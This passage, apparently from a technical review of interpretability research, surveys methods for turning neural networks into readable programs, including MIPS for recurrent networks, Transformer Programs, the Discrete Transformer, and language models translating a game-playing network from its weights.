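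Hayes and colleagues then tested the programs by causal replacement, starting with the best-matched heads. A program replaces only the attention weights, which determine how much the head draws from each position. The head's other parameters still determine what information it takes from those positions. Perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average when programs replaced the attention weights in a quarter of the heads.

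Some heads matter so little that removing them hardly changes the network, so Hayes and colleagues ran the same test with the heads' outputs set to zero. In GPT-2 and the 3B Llama, replacing heads with programs did less damage than zeroing them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed. They take this to mean that the first heads in the order are largely removable, and that the programs' advantage comes from the later ones. Programs from the wrong category did far more damage than zeroing, raising perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads.

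On six question-answering benchmarks, replacing 30% to 40% of the heads with programs did not significantly reduce scores. Deleting the heads had nearly the same effect until about half were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can almost completely capture what the replaced heads do, but for those two models the benchmarks mostly show that the heads were not needed for these questions. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and the 3B Llama are better evidence that the programs carry useful information.

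### Translating weights without running the network

All the methods in this section so far begin by running the target network. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) instead had language models translate a network into Python from its weights. The network plays a small version of Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to hit bricks.

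Researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write the weights of a working game-playing network in a single reply, without training it or running any code. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated this and obtained three Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. They suspected that Astra first designs a strategy and then encodes it in the weights. If so, the strategy should be recoverable as a program.

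Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, worked on the task separately. Each had the network's weights and architecture, and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or any of its layers, or to simulate the game. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four.

Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Across 1,000 games, they averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network. Both translations gave the same account of how the network works. Two of its units detect the ball's direction, and another four calculate the column where it will land, accounting for bounces off the walls. The second layer then steers the paddle to that column. The network ignores the bricks. In a further test, both models received no information about the game and still produced programs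 that matched the network on every board.

The models also translated three other written networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1. The programs matched the networks in every state tested, including their mistakes. The models must have used the weights and not only knowledge of Breakout, because a correct strategy for the game would have scored far better than the last two networks and matched their behaviour poorly.

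Astra had described the Breakout network's design when it wrote the network, and both translations agreed with that description. This kind of check on mechanism is rarely possible because trained networks come with no such description.

The safeguards were fairly weak. No technical barrier prevented the models from running the network, although another AI agent later checked that they had followed the instructions. The study took three days, and language models from the same families wrote most of its code, which nobody has independently reviewed.

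The larger limitation is that these networks were written by a language model rather than trained. Astra's Breakout network uses only about 4% of its available weights, and many of these are so large that its units act as on-off switches. A network of the same design trained by reinforcement learning uses nearly all of its weights, and their typical size is 0.08. The written network already resembles a program, so translating it is closer to decompiling code than to explaining a trained network.

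Goworek and colleagues do not report translating a trained game network into code, but they asked Astra to describe three such networks from their weights, this time without Python or the rules of the game. It recovered the layout of the board reliably but missed much of how the games work. For a network trained to play Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. But it concluded that the player hits a mole by stepping onto it, when in this version the player has to reach the mole and then choose the action that normally does nothing.

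## Turning a recurrent network's hidden states into Python

A recurrent network's hidden state is its only memory. To write the network as a program, it is therefore enough to work out what the hidden state stores and how each new input changes it. MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which Michaud and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this automatically and without a language model:

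1. Train recurrent networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one found that makes no mistakes on a test.
2. Simplify its weights.
3. Run it on the training inputs, record the hidden states and group those that nearly coincide.
4. Give each group a name made of bits or whole numbers.
5. List how each input changes these names, which gives a lookup table.
6. Find a short formula that reproduces each table.
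7. Insert the formulas into a Python loop that reads one input at a time.

The automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted need a separate state for every value of a running total. If MIPS can match the hidden states to whole numbers, the single rule "add the input to the total" replaces the automaton's separate states.

### Finding a small network

In the recurrent networks that MIPS trains, the update function $f$ and the output function $g$ are small networks. Five numbers set the size of the whole network: the number of values in the hidden state (up to 128), and the width and depth of $f$ and of $g$. There are about 75 million combinations, which MIPS ranks by simplicity. A shallower $g$ counts most, then a shallower $f$, then fewer hidden values, and then narrower layers.

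For each size it tries, MIPS trains five networks from different random starting weights and tests them on 65,536 samples. If none is perfect, it moves to a larger size. Once one succeeds, it uses binary search to look for a smaller size that also works. This search is certain to find the smallest size that works only if every size ranked above a successful one also succeeds, which isn't guaranteed.

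The ranking can produce odd results. MIPS selected a network with one hidden value and a layer of 229 units for the parity of the last two bits, but one with two hidden values and a layer of only five units for the parity of the last three. The 229-unit network ranks as simpler because it has one fewer hidden value, which outweighs any number of extra units.

The number of hidden values can still reflect how much the network needs to remember. When the task was to output the number from $k$ steps earlier, the chosen network had $k+1$ hidden values, exactly enough to hold the current number and the $k$ before it. The network for binary addition has two hidden values and one layer of four units, for a total of 33 parameters. MIPS therefore starts from networks that are about as easy to describe as possible. It would have to skip the step of choosing a small network if someone else had already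 trained the network to be described.

### Simplifying the weights

Many different sets of weights compute the same function. A network that adds the last two numbers could store those two numbers, or it could store their sum and the more recent number. When the update is linear, it has the form

$$h_i = W h_{i-1} + V x_i + b$$

For any invertible matrix $A$, the network can store $Ah$ instead of $h$. Its outputs stay the same if $AWA^{-1}$ replaces $W$, $AV$ replaces $V$, $Ab$ replaces $b$, and the output function undoes $A$. Training starts from random weights, so it ends at an arbitrary member of this family. MIPS looks for a simpler member by applying five "normalisers" in a fixed order:

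- **Whitening** rescales and mixes the hidden values so that they have the same typical size and no correlation. Its only purpose is to make the next calculation more stable.
- **Jordan normal form** makes $W$ as nearly diagonal as possible. If $W$ is diagonal, each hidden value depends only on its own previous value and the input. Some matrices cannot be made diagonal, such as one that moves each stored number along a queue. Jordan form then leaves ones just above the diagonal.
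- **The Toeplitz transformation** leaves $W$ alone and uses the remaining freedom to simplify $V$, which controls how the input enters.
- **De-biasing** removes any part of the constant $b$ that has no effect on later steps, and adjusts the output function to compensate.
- **Quantisation** rounds every weight that lies within 0.01 of a whole number.

The first four leave the network's outputs unchanged, but rounding can alter the outputs slightly. If the update is non-linear, MIPS ignores the non-linear parts when computing $W$.

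The Jordan step needs a generous tolerance. Consider

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ \delta & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If $\delta$ is 0, this matrix is already in Jordan form and describes a queue with two places. If $\delta$ is 0.0001, the exact Jordan form is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and −0.01, and the queue is no longer visible. Training never produces an exact zero, so MIPS treats values below 0.7 as zero at this step.

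Michaud and colleagues show the effect on a network that adds the last five numbers. The table gives the update rules for its five variables, where $x$ is the new input:

| Without normalisers | With normalisers |
|---|---|
| next a = −b + c + 190 | next a = x |
| next b = b − c − d − e + x + 480 | next b = a |
| next c = b − e + 8 | next c = b |
| next d = −b + e − x + 472 | next d = c |
| next e = a + b − e − 187 | next e = d |
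| output = −d + 483 | output = a + b + c + d + e |

Both programs give the correct sums, but only the one on the right is readable. It keeps the last five numbers in a queue and adds them up. In some cases the normalisers also turned a failure into a success.

### Reading hidden states as bits

Every input history could in principle leave a slightly different hidden state. Tight clusters of hidden states suggest that the network has merged histories that it will treat alike from then on. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the limiting case, in which so many hidden states coincide that every new input leads to an existing one. The hidden states then form a finite automaton that gives the same outputs as the network.

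For binary addition, 10,000 recorded hidden states fall into four clusters. Two bits have four combinations, so MIPS represents each cluster as a pair of bits. The positions of the clusters don't show which one is 00, which is 01 and so on, because they sometimes form a neat parallelogram and sometimes look random. MIPS therefore tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

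The assignment affects the program's length because it determines what each bit means. If one bit is the output and the other is the carry, both update rules are short. If the second bit instead records whether the output and the carry differ, the program has to reconstruct the carry each time it uses it.

With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ clusters and $(2^b)!$ assignments:

| Bits | Clusters | Assignments | Time at a million per second |
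|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 | under a thousandth of a second |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | 0.04 seconds |
| 4 | 16 | about 2 × 10¹³ | 242 days |

Many assignments only swap the names of the bits. Skipping these would divide the total for four bits by 24, but the search would still take ten days. MIPS solved the task of outputting the parity of the last three bits, which requires a network to distinguish eight states, but failed on the last four bits, which require 16. Michaud and colleagues do not say why, but the number of assignments would be enough to explain the failure.

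### The binary adder

Once the clusters have names, the update function becomes a lookup table. The adder has four states and four possible pairs of input bits, so its table has 16 rows. The next state turns out to depend only on how many of three bits are 1, namely the carry and the two inputs:

| Number of 1s | Next output bit | Next carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
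| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS can always write such a table as a list of every combination that gives 1, joined by "or". If the order of the bits doesn't matter, it also tries a formula based on their sum, and it keeps the shortest correct formula. For the carry, the list has four combinations, whereas the sum needs only one comparison. With clearer variable names and slightly condensed, the finished program is:

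```python
def add(s, t):
    out, carry = 0, 0
    result = []
    for i in range(10):
        out, carry = s[i] ^ t[i] ^ carry, s[i] + t[i] + carry > 1
        result.append(out)
    return result
```

The symbol `^` is "exclusive or", so the output bit is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The program reads the lowest bit first, as people do when they add on paper. To add 3 (binary 0011) and 6 (binary 0110), it goes through these steps:

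| Step | Bit of 3 | Bit of 6 | Carry in | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outputs, from the lowest bit up, are 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9. The remaining six steps output 0. Engineers call this method a ripple-carry adder, and MIPS recovered it without seeing any human code. The loop has ten steps, so the program drops any carry out of the tenth bit. (The Dafny proof mentioned earlier is for ten-bit numbers.)

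Some recovered programs are more complicated than their task requires. Bitwise AND needs no memory, since each output depends only on the current pair of bits, but MIPS's program for it keeps two bits of memory and updates one of them with a list of six combinations. After a pair such as 01, its memory records whether the previous pair was 00, which never affects the output. This is probably because the network's hidden state keeps a faint trace of earlier inputs, which the clustering picked up.

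### Reading hidden states as whole numbers

On tasks with whole numbers, the hidden states often lie on a regular grid. Suppose a network has one hidden value, and the recorded values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The differences between pairs are 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and 6.0, and the largest number that divides all of them is 1.5. Each value therefore has the form $1.5k + 0.2$:

| Hidden value | 1.7 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
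|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

MIPS replaces the hidden values with 1, 2, 4 and 5. The value for $k = 3$, which would be 4.7, is missing because no recorded input produced it. A formula fitted to the other values will usually work for $k = 3$ too.

The starting point of the scale is arbitrary, so the same values also have the form $1.5k + 1.7$, with $k$ equal to 0, 1, 3 and 4. The arbitrary starting point explains some strange constants in the published programs. For example, the program for a running total starts a variable at 884, subtracts each input from it, and outputs 884 minus the variable.

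MIPS finds the spacing with Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder and repeats until the remainder is zero. With exact arithmetic, small errors in the data would give the wrong answer. If two differences came out as 1.51 and 2.99 instead of 1.5 and 3.0, the algorithm would return a spacing of 0.01 instead of 1.5. MIPS therefore stops once the remainder falls below a threshold, and it uses hidden states from only a small region so that errors have less chance to build up. It tries many thresholds and regions and keeps the grid that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the whole numbers and the leftover errors.

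With two hidden values, the grid has cells instead of steps. MIPS computes the areas of many parallelograms whose sides join recorded points, and the greatest common divisor of these areas is the area of one cell. Different parallelograms can generate the same grid. For example, the vectors (3, 5) and (4, 7) generate every point with whole-number coordinates, because their parallelogram has an area of 3 × 7 − 5 × 4 = 1. MIPS shortens such vectors by repeatedly subtracting whole multiples of one from the other, which here gives two vectors of length 1 along the axes. The method extends to more dimensions.

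If the network is linear, MIPS can instead compute the directions of the grid from the weights, because an input that arrived $m$ steps ago contributes a whole-number multiple of the vector $W^m V$ to the hidden state. When the network's task is to add the last two numbers, only $V$ and $WV$ are large enough to matter.

MIPS then fits formulas to the resulting tables. It first tries a linear formula with coefficients rounded to whole numbers. If that fails, it uses the brute-force symbolic regression from AI Feynman, which tries every expression of up to six symbols, with operations such as addition, subtraction, multiplication, remainders and absolute values. A formula has to match 100 entries exactly. If none does, MIPS inserts a placeholder, so the program still runs but gives wrong answers.

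### Results in 2024

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 small tasks that their recurrent networks could learn perfectly, and it solved 32 of them. They gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024, which solved 30. Both solved 19 tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19. The table groups the tasks by the part of MIPS that was meant to find the formulas:

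| Method for the formulas | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Boolean formula | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Brute-force search | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| None suitable | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 32 | 30 |

MIPS solved nearly all the linear tasks but did poorly on those where it had to search for a formula. Fourteen of the 32 tasks it solved consist of copying a recent number or adding up earlier ones.

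The two systems had different information. GPT-4 Turbo saw lists of ten numbers from the training data, proposed a formula and turned it into Python. It had three independent attempts and could not revise a program after a mismatch. MIPS's networks trained on at least 10,000 batches of 4,096 examples, or about 41 million examples. GPT-4 Turbo's results also look partly accidental, because it solved the tasks of summing the last four, five, six and seven numbers but failed on the last two and the last three.

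In January 2024, MIPS solved some benchmark tasks that a language model missed. Michaud and colleagues point out that their benchmark can show only this. They do not claim that MIPS is better at programming overall, because language models can write many programs outside the class they studied.

Later publications have not updated that comparison. The journal version, published in *Entropy* in December 2024, gives the same totals and still uses GPT-4 Turbo. *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a master's thesis from MIT, also reports 32 of 62. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares its Discrete Transformer with MIPS but reuses MIPS's 2024 scores and tests no language model. It also reports perfect MIPS scores on two tasks, finding the larger and the smaller of the last two numbers, although neither is among the 62 in the published results.

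Results on other benchmarks are not a substitute, because the tasks differ. *CodeARC* (2025) found that o3-mini, the best of 18 language models, could infer 52.7% of its Python functions from examples and queries. Models have improved a great deal since then. In 2026, Goworek and colleagues found that two language models could translate a game-playing network from its weights. There is little reason to think that a model capable of this would fail on the 13 tasks, which include finding the sum of the last two numbers and the parity of a string.

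### Why extractions failed

Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. One is a noisy lookup table. When the task is to subtract the previous number's absolute value from the current number's, the hidden states almost form a grid, but MIPS assigns the wrong whole number to a few of them. A person can still see the rule in the resulting table, but MIPS can't because it accepts only exact formulas. Michaud and colleagues suggest extracting the rule from training examples with a smaller range of numbers.

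Another remedy would be to penalise mismatches, as the search methods described earlier do, instead of forbidding them. But some of the odd entries may be real quirks of the network, and a tolerant search would ignore them.

The other cause is continuous computation. MIPS assumes that the hidden state takes discrete values, but a network can use a continuous scale. MIPS failed on the tasks of finding the most frequent number for this reason. To decide whether 0 or 1 is more common, for instance, a network could store the size of the lead on a scale whose steps shrink as the lead grows. The stored value would show which number is ahead, but the possible values would be unevenly spaced, so no grid would fit them. Zhang and colleagues designed their network to handle real-valued quantities and tested it on tasks that MIPS cannot represent, such as moving averages.

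The limits of the formula search probably explain some of the other failures. The network that tracks the smallest number seen so far has one hidden value, a layer of two units and a test error of zero, so noise is an unlikely cause. The search has no operation for the smaller of two numbers, and even the expression $a + b - |a - b|$, which gives twice the smaller number, takes eight symbols, over the limit of six. Addition in base 3 also failed despite a test error of zero. The natural formula for each digit of the sum, the remainder of carry + s + t after division by 3, takes seven symbols. A higher limit might fix these cases, though each extra symbol makes the search take several times longer.

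MIPS did not find the program for a task whose output alternates between 0 and 1, whatever the input. This failure remains puzzling because the network was linear and had no error.

### What a solved task establishes

The accuracy that Michaud and colleagues report for a solved task equals fidelity only because each network was itself perfect on a test. A test of 65,536 random samples would include practically all of the 1,024 possible strings of ten bits, but at most a sixteenth of the 1,048,576 possible inputs for adding two ten-bit numbers. A network also needed only one perfect batch to qualify, and a network that was wrong on one input in 65,536 would pass a given batch about 37% of the time. On longer inputs, the program's rule stays exact while small errors in the network's weights can accumulate, so their outputs may differ.

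MIPS derives the program's variables from the hidden states, so it does provide some evidence about mechanism. But the evidence is about what the network stores between steps, and even there it leaves some choices open. One task simulates a weight on a spring, pushed by a force $u_i$ at each step. The textbook method stores the position $s$ and the velocity $v$:

$$v_i = v_{i-1} + u_i - s_{i-1}, \qquad s_i = s_{i-1} + v_i$$

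MIPS's program instead stores the current and previous positions, apart from constants and a sign, and computes $s_i = s_{i-1} - s_{i-2} + u_i$. The two methods are equivalent because the velocity is the difference between the two positions. They correspond to two ways of drawing the same grid, so the hidden states alone can't show whether the network uses the velocity or the previous position.

MIPS also replaces the calculation within each step with whatever formula fits the table. For bitwise OR, its program checks whether $s + t > 0$. The network for this task is linear, so it cannot compute OR exactly. Its reported error equals the training loss when every output is off by 0.25. The formula $(s+t)/2 + 0.25$ has exactly this error. It gives 0.25, 0.75 or 1.25 when zero, one or two of the bits are 1, and these round to 0, 1 and 1. The network therefore seems to average its inputs and rely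 on rounding, rather than make the program's comparison.

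## Training transformers that can be converted into code

MIPS can identify a recurrent network's variables because the networks it trains are small and store their whole memory in a few numbers. A transformer has a much larger working memory. It stores a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at every input position. Each attention head and feed-forward layer reads from this list and adds its result to it.

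These lists don't divide neatly into variables. Zhang and colleagues name superposition as the main obstacle. A feature of the input often corresponds to a combination of many numbers, called a direction, and the directions of different features overlap. For example, a network could store three yes-or-no features in only two numbers by using three directions 120° apart. To read feature A, a later layer measures how far the stored point lies along A's direction. The reading is 1 if only A is present, but 0.5 if B is present too, because B's direction points partly away from A's. If all three are present, they cancel out, and the stored point is the same as when none is. The network can still work if the features rarely occur together, but symbolic regression needs the value of each variable, and neither of the two stored numbers gives the value of a single feature.

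In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) note that different attention heads can write to the same part of the residual stream, which makes it hard to trace how information flows between them. They prevented this overlap by constraining the network before training, so that they could convert the trained network directly into code.

### Transformer Programs

In a Transformer Program, the residual stream consists of named variables, each in its own section. The stream starts with two, the symbol and its position. Every head and feed-forward layer adds a new variable, so none overwrites another's result. Most variables are categorical, meaning they take one of a fixed number of values.

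A head selects three variables to read: a query, a key and a value. Its matching rule specifies one value of the key that matches each value of the query. The head attends only to the nearest position with a matching key, or to the start of the input if there is none, and copies the value variable from that position. This is called hard attention, whereas an ordinary head takes a weighted average across positions.

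Other heads count the matching positions, and the feed-forward layers are lookup tables with two inputs. A classifier then scores each possible answer with a weighted sum over the variables and outputs the highest-scoring one.

Friedman and colleagues illustrate the design with a task in which letters and numbers alternate and the last symbol is a letter. The network has to output the number that followed this letter earlier. For the input a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. They trained a network with two layers of one head each, and it made no mistakes on the test set. The first head copies the previous symbol:

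| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Output of the first head | (start) | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

At position 7, the second head attends to a position where the first head's output is "a". This is position 2, so the head copies the symbol there, 1.

Even this network has about 2 × 10²² possible settings, before counting the classifier's weights. The first head can choose its three variables in 8 ways and the second in 27, and each has 10¹⁰ possible matching rules. That is far too many to try one by one. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, works by small adjustments, but a choice between two variables is all or nothing. Friedman and colleagues therefore give each option an adjustable score and convert the scores into weights with a formula called Gumbel-Softmax:

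$$w_i = \frac{e^{(z_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j + g_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of option $i$, $g_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. If there are two options and one's score plus noise is 1 higher than the other's, it gets 58% of the weight at a temperature of 3, 73% at 1 and almost all of it at 0.01. At high temperatures, a head therefore reads a mixture of variables, which training can shift gradually. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training, then kept the most probable option for each choice.

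The conversion into Python is mechanical. Each matching rule becomes a series of if-statements, each feed-forward layer becomes a table, and the classifier's weights go into a separate file. The program gives the same outputs as the final network, and each function corresponds to one component. The program therefore works the way the network does by construction, which is hard to establish for an existing network.

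The programs can still be long. Friedman and colleagues examined one that sorts up to eight symbols with more than 99% accuracy. It has about 300 lines, not counting the classifier's weights, and relies on various rules of thumb. For example, one head checks for a 1 when the network is filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. If it finds a 1, it raises the score of 1 at the first two positions. A person would write a sorting program in RASP with two layers and one head, whereas the best learned program used three layers with eight heads each.

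The best learned programs got more than 99% of the output symbols right on five of seven tasks from the original RASP paper, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 symbols. They reached 98.4% on "double histogram", which is counting how many different symbols occur as often as the current one, and 75.7% on ranking symbols by frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most of the tasks, and in the hardest setting their accuracy was more than 50 percentage points higher. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training, because for many tasks they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand that training failed to find.

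The constraints did not hurt performance on one practical task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The Transformer Program had an F1 score (which accounts for both missed names and false alarms) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer of the same kind.

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to improve the training. Their method shifts from Gumbel-Softmax to a variant that can give an option a weight of exactly zero as the temperature falls. They also made both kinds of attention more flexible. The programs became shorter on every task tested, falling from 5,520 lines to 827 on one text-classification task. Accuracy on frequency ranking rose from 76.4% to 80.8%.

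Their largest gain, on double histogram, is less convincing. They report 91.8%, compared with 66.8% for the original method, but Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4% with that same original method. The result may depend heavily on the random starting point or on the settings.

### The Discrete Transformer

A categorical variable is a poor fit for a position in metres or a moving average. The Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues keeps the separate variables but makes each one a single real number. It also divides the work strictly between two kinds of component:

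- Attention heads only move values. Each picks one earlier or current position and copies a number from it unchanged.
- Small feed-forward modules do arithmetic. Each reads two variables at one position and outputs one number.

The network's output is a weighted sum of all the variables. Training uses the sampling method of Lai-Dang and colleagues and lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1 over 50 passes through a million examples. Zhang and colleagues observed that the networks usually learned the task while their choices were still blends and settled on definite choices slightly later.

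The extraction then has three stages. The first identifies what each head does by testing, on recorded attention patterns, whether it attends a fixed number of positions back or to the largest or smallest value among the last few. A head passes if it fits either pattern often enough. Some heads fit neither, but in the cases that Zhang and colleagues traced, these heads' outputs did not affect the result.

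In the second stage, PySR searches for a formula for each module from recorded inputs and outputs. With only two inputs, the search is fairly easy. The third stage assembles the program backwards from the network's output. It drops variables with very small weights and replaces each remaining variable with its definition, repeating this for the variables in each definition until only the original inputs are left.

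Modules with two inputs can't perform every operation in one step. A small network with two-input modules failed to compute the parity of the last three bits, while the same network with three-input modules was almost exact. If the network is larger than necessary, several components learn the same operation and all of them end up in the code. A network with four layers of four heads and four modules produced a 78-line program for adding two numbers. A mild penalty on the output weights reduced the program to 22 lines.

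### The parity program

The task of computing the parity of the last two bits shows what the extraction produces. The output should be 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Slightly condensed, the extracted program is:

```python
V0 = current_bit
V1 = previous_bit
V2 = previous_bit
V3 = (V1 - 0.41) * (V0 - 0.41) * 3.57 - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

Two heads fetch the previous bit, and one module combines it with the current bit. If $x$ is the current bit and $y$ the previous one, multiplying out the fourth line gives

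$$V_3 = 3.57xy - 1.46x - 1.46y - 0.01$$

Substituting this into the last line gives

$$\text{output} = 0.99x + 0.99y - 2.00xy + 0.01$$

This is very close to $x + y - 2xy$, which is exactly the parity of two bits:

| $x$ | $y$ | Program's output | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.01 | 0 |

The small errors arise because the published code rounds its coefficients to two decimals. Zhang and colleagues report an error of about a millionth for the program itself.

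The part of this program that represents the heads describes the mechanism well, because the network does fetch the previous bit twice. The formula for the module is weaker evidence of how the network works. The modules are small networks of a kind that typically computes piecewise-linear functions, and such a network can't multiply two arbitrary numbers. But the module only receives bits, and for bits $xy$ equals $\max(0, x + y - 1)$, so PySR could return either formula. Which one it returns depends on how PySR chooses between formulas, not on the module. Similarly, MIPS expresses bitwise OR as a comparison, but the network may not compute it that way.

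### Comparison with MIPS

Zhang and colleagues took most of their tasks from the MIPS benchmark, leaving out those whose rules PySR's usual operators can't express, and added five with continuous values. The table gives the accuracy of the extracted programs:

| Task | MIPS | Discrete Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Division by 3 in binary | not solved | 0.67 |
| Motion under a magnetic force | not solved | 0.02 |
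| Balanced brackets | not solved | 0.98 |
| Binary addition | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 20 other whole-number tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the 24 whole-number tasks, the Discrete Transformer solved 20 and MIPS solved 21, although two of the MIPS scores are missing from its published results. The five continuous tasks are an exponential moving average, the height of a falling object, two simpler patterns of decline and a damped oscillator. The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer had typical errors below 0.01 on all five tasks, none of which MIPS can represent.

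The failures probably come from training rather than extraction, because the programs are about as wrong as the networks. For division by 3, the program's typical error and the square root of the network's training loss are both 0.469. For the magnetic force, both figures are about 10.6. The match also suggests that the programs' errors measure distance from the correct answers, although Zhang and colleagues present them as evidence of the extraction's fidelity.

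The two systems also handle tasks with a running result differently. A recurrent network in MIPS has to keep a running total in its hidden state. The Discrete Transformer receives ten inputs, then writes ten answers one at a time, with access to its earlier answers. To compute a running total, its program adds the current number, which is the previous total once it has started writing answers, to the number nine positions back, which is the next input. The network therefore never has to store a total, but the program is right only for lists of ten because the distance depends on the list's length.

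This also explains how a transformer can score 1.00 on the parity of a whole string, which no C-RASP program can compute in a single pass. Each step can use the previous answer, so it only has to compute the parity of two bits.

### Do accurate programs contain the intended algorithm?

In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 Transformer Programs, using 48 network sizes for each of nine tasks and five random starts for each size. Earlier work had measured the share of output symbols that were right. Lee and colleagues also measured the share of complete answers that were right, and used a logic solver to search for inputs on which a program fails. They counted a failure only if it occurred when they ran the Python program on that input.

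They then changed the training for several tasks, mainly by adding or rebalancing examples. The table shows selected programs, not averages over random starts:

| Task | Symbols right | Complete answers right | Complete answers right, final version | Error found in final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% | 100% | no |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | no |
| Double histogram | 98.4% | 97.5% | 100% | no |
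| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.8% | 99.8% | yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% | yes |
| Brackets, two types | 99.4% | 95.8% | 96.5% | yes |
| Frequency ranking | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% | yes |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% | yes |
| Addition with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% | 84.2% | yes |

A program for addition could thus get three-quarters of the symbols right but almost never give the right sum. "No error found" applies only to inputs of at most six or seven symbols. The improvement in frequency ranking is also hard to interpret, because the final test contained more ties and the score comes from the network before its choices became definite.

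The first sorting program scored perfectly on its test, but given six 3s, it returned a 1 followed by five 3s. No algorithm that works by rearranging its input could do this. Only one of five networks trained with the final method sorted every short input correctly, and Lee and colleagues found it after about 30 exploratory runs.

The histogram task, which is to count how often each symbol occurs, makes it clearer what the programs compute. One program with a perfect test score returned "six" for seven copies of the symbol 4. Its code counts to seven correctly, but seven was never an answer in the training examples, so the classifier could not choose it. Lee and colleagues then ran another network of the same size on all 335,922 possible inputs, and it was wrong on 42. A random test of 2,000 of these inputs would miss all 42 about 78% of the time.

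After they added examples with larger counts, all five retrained networks were right on every one of the 335,922 inputs. It would be natural to assume that such a network counts the symbols and outputs the count. For the same seven 4s, however, the code of one retrained program shows something odder:

| Contribution to the score | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The count, 7 | 8.8 | −7.0 |
| The sum of the counts, 49 | 102.8 | 192.6 |
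| Everything else | −57.2 | −117.8 |
| Total | 54.4 | 67.8 |

The count itself favours the wrong answer, but a second variable, the sum of the counts at all seven positions, outweighs it. The program is correct on every possible input, but it isn't the simple rule a person would write. This example shows the difference between behaviour and mechanism clearly because the behaviour and code are both fully available.

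Results were worse for frequency ranking, in which a program should list the symbols in its input from most to least common. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct output is 4, 3, 1, but the original program returned 4, 4, 1 and the retrained one returned 4, 1, 1. In both cases, a correct count shifted the scores towards the wrong symbol. Lee and colleagues could explain these errors but did not recover the full algorithm from either program. Each program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 interacting components, so even an exact description of a network can be too long to understand.

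Lowering the temperature causes some of the errors. Midway through training, while its choices were still blends of several options, a network for addition got 90.5% of complete answers right, but the program that Lee and colleagues extracted from it then got only 14.2% right. By the end of training, this had risen to 56.1%. On double histogram, all five networks exceeded 99.8% at some point, but their final scores ranged from 32% to 100%. Lee and colleagues also found that a version of the improvements from Lai-Dang and colleagues did not help with frequency ranking, where it got an average of 65% of symbols right, compared with 82% for the original method.

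### Explaining a network built to be explained

All of these programs describe networks that researchers designed for conversion. Transformer Programs aren't used as chatbots, and the language models that people do use have overlapping features, which this approach forbids. Friedman and colleagues say they want to build a more interpretable transformer rather than extract rules from an existing one, so their approach doesn't solve the problem of describing a given network.

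One reply is to use the constrained network for the task directly, just as a program can replace a neural driver. This makes sense where the network remains accurate, as it did for finding names in news articles. It is much less attractive for addition, where the best final program still gets nearly a quarter of the sums wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also reply that their network is a controlled setting in which to study extraction. *Tracr* argues for such settings because researchers can check their interpretation of a compiled network against the known program it was compiled from. Transformer Programs have the further advantage that training finds the algorithm, and the result can be as untidy as the sorting program. A researcher could hide the code of such a network, apply a black-box method to the network and see whether the method recovers the same computation.

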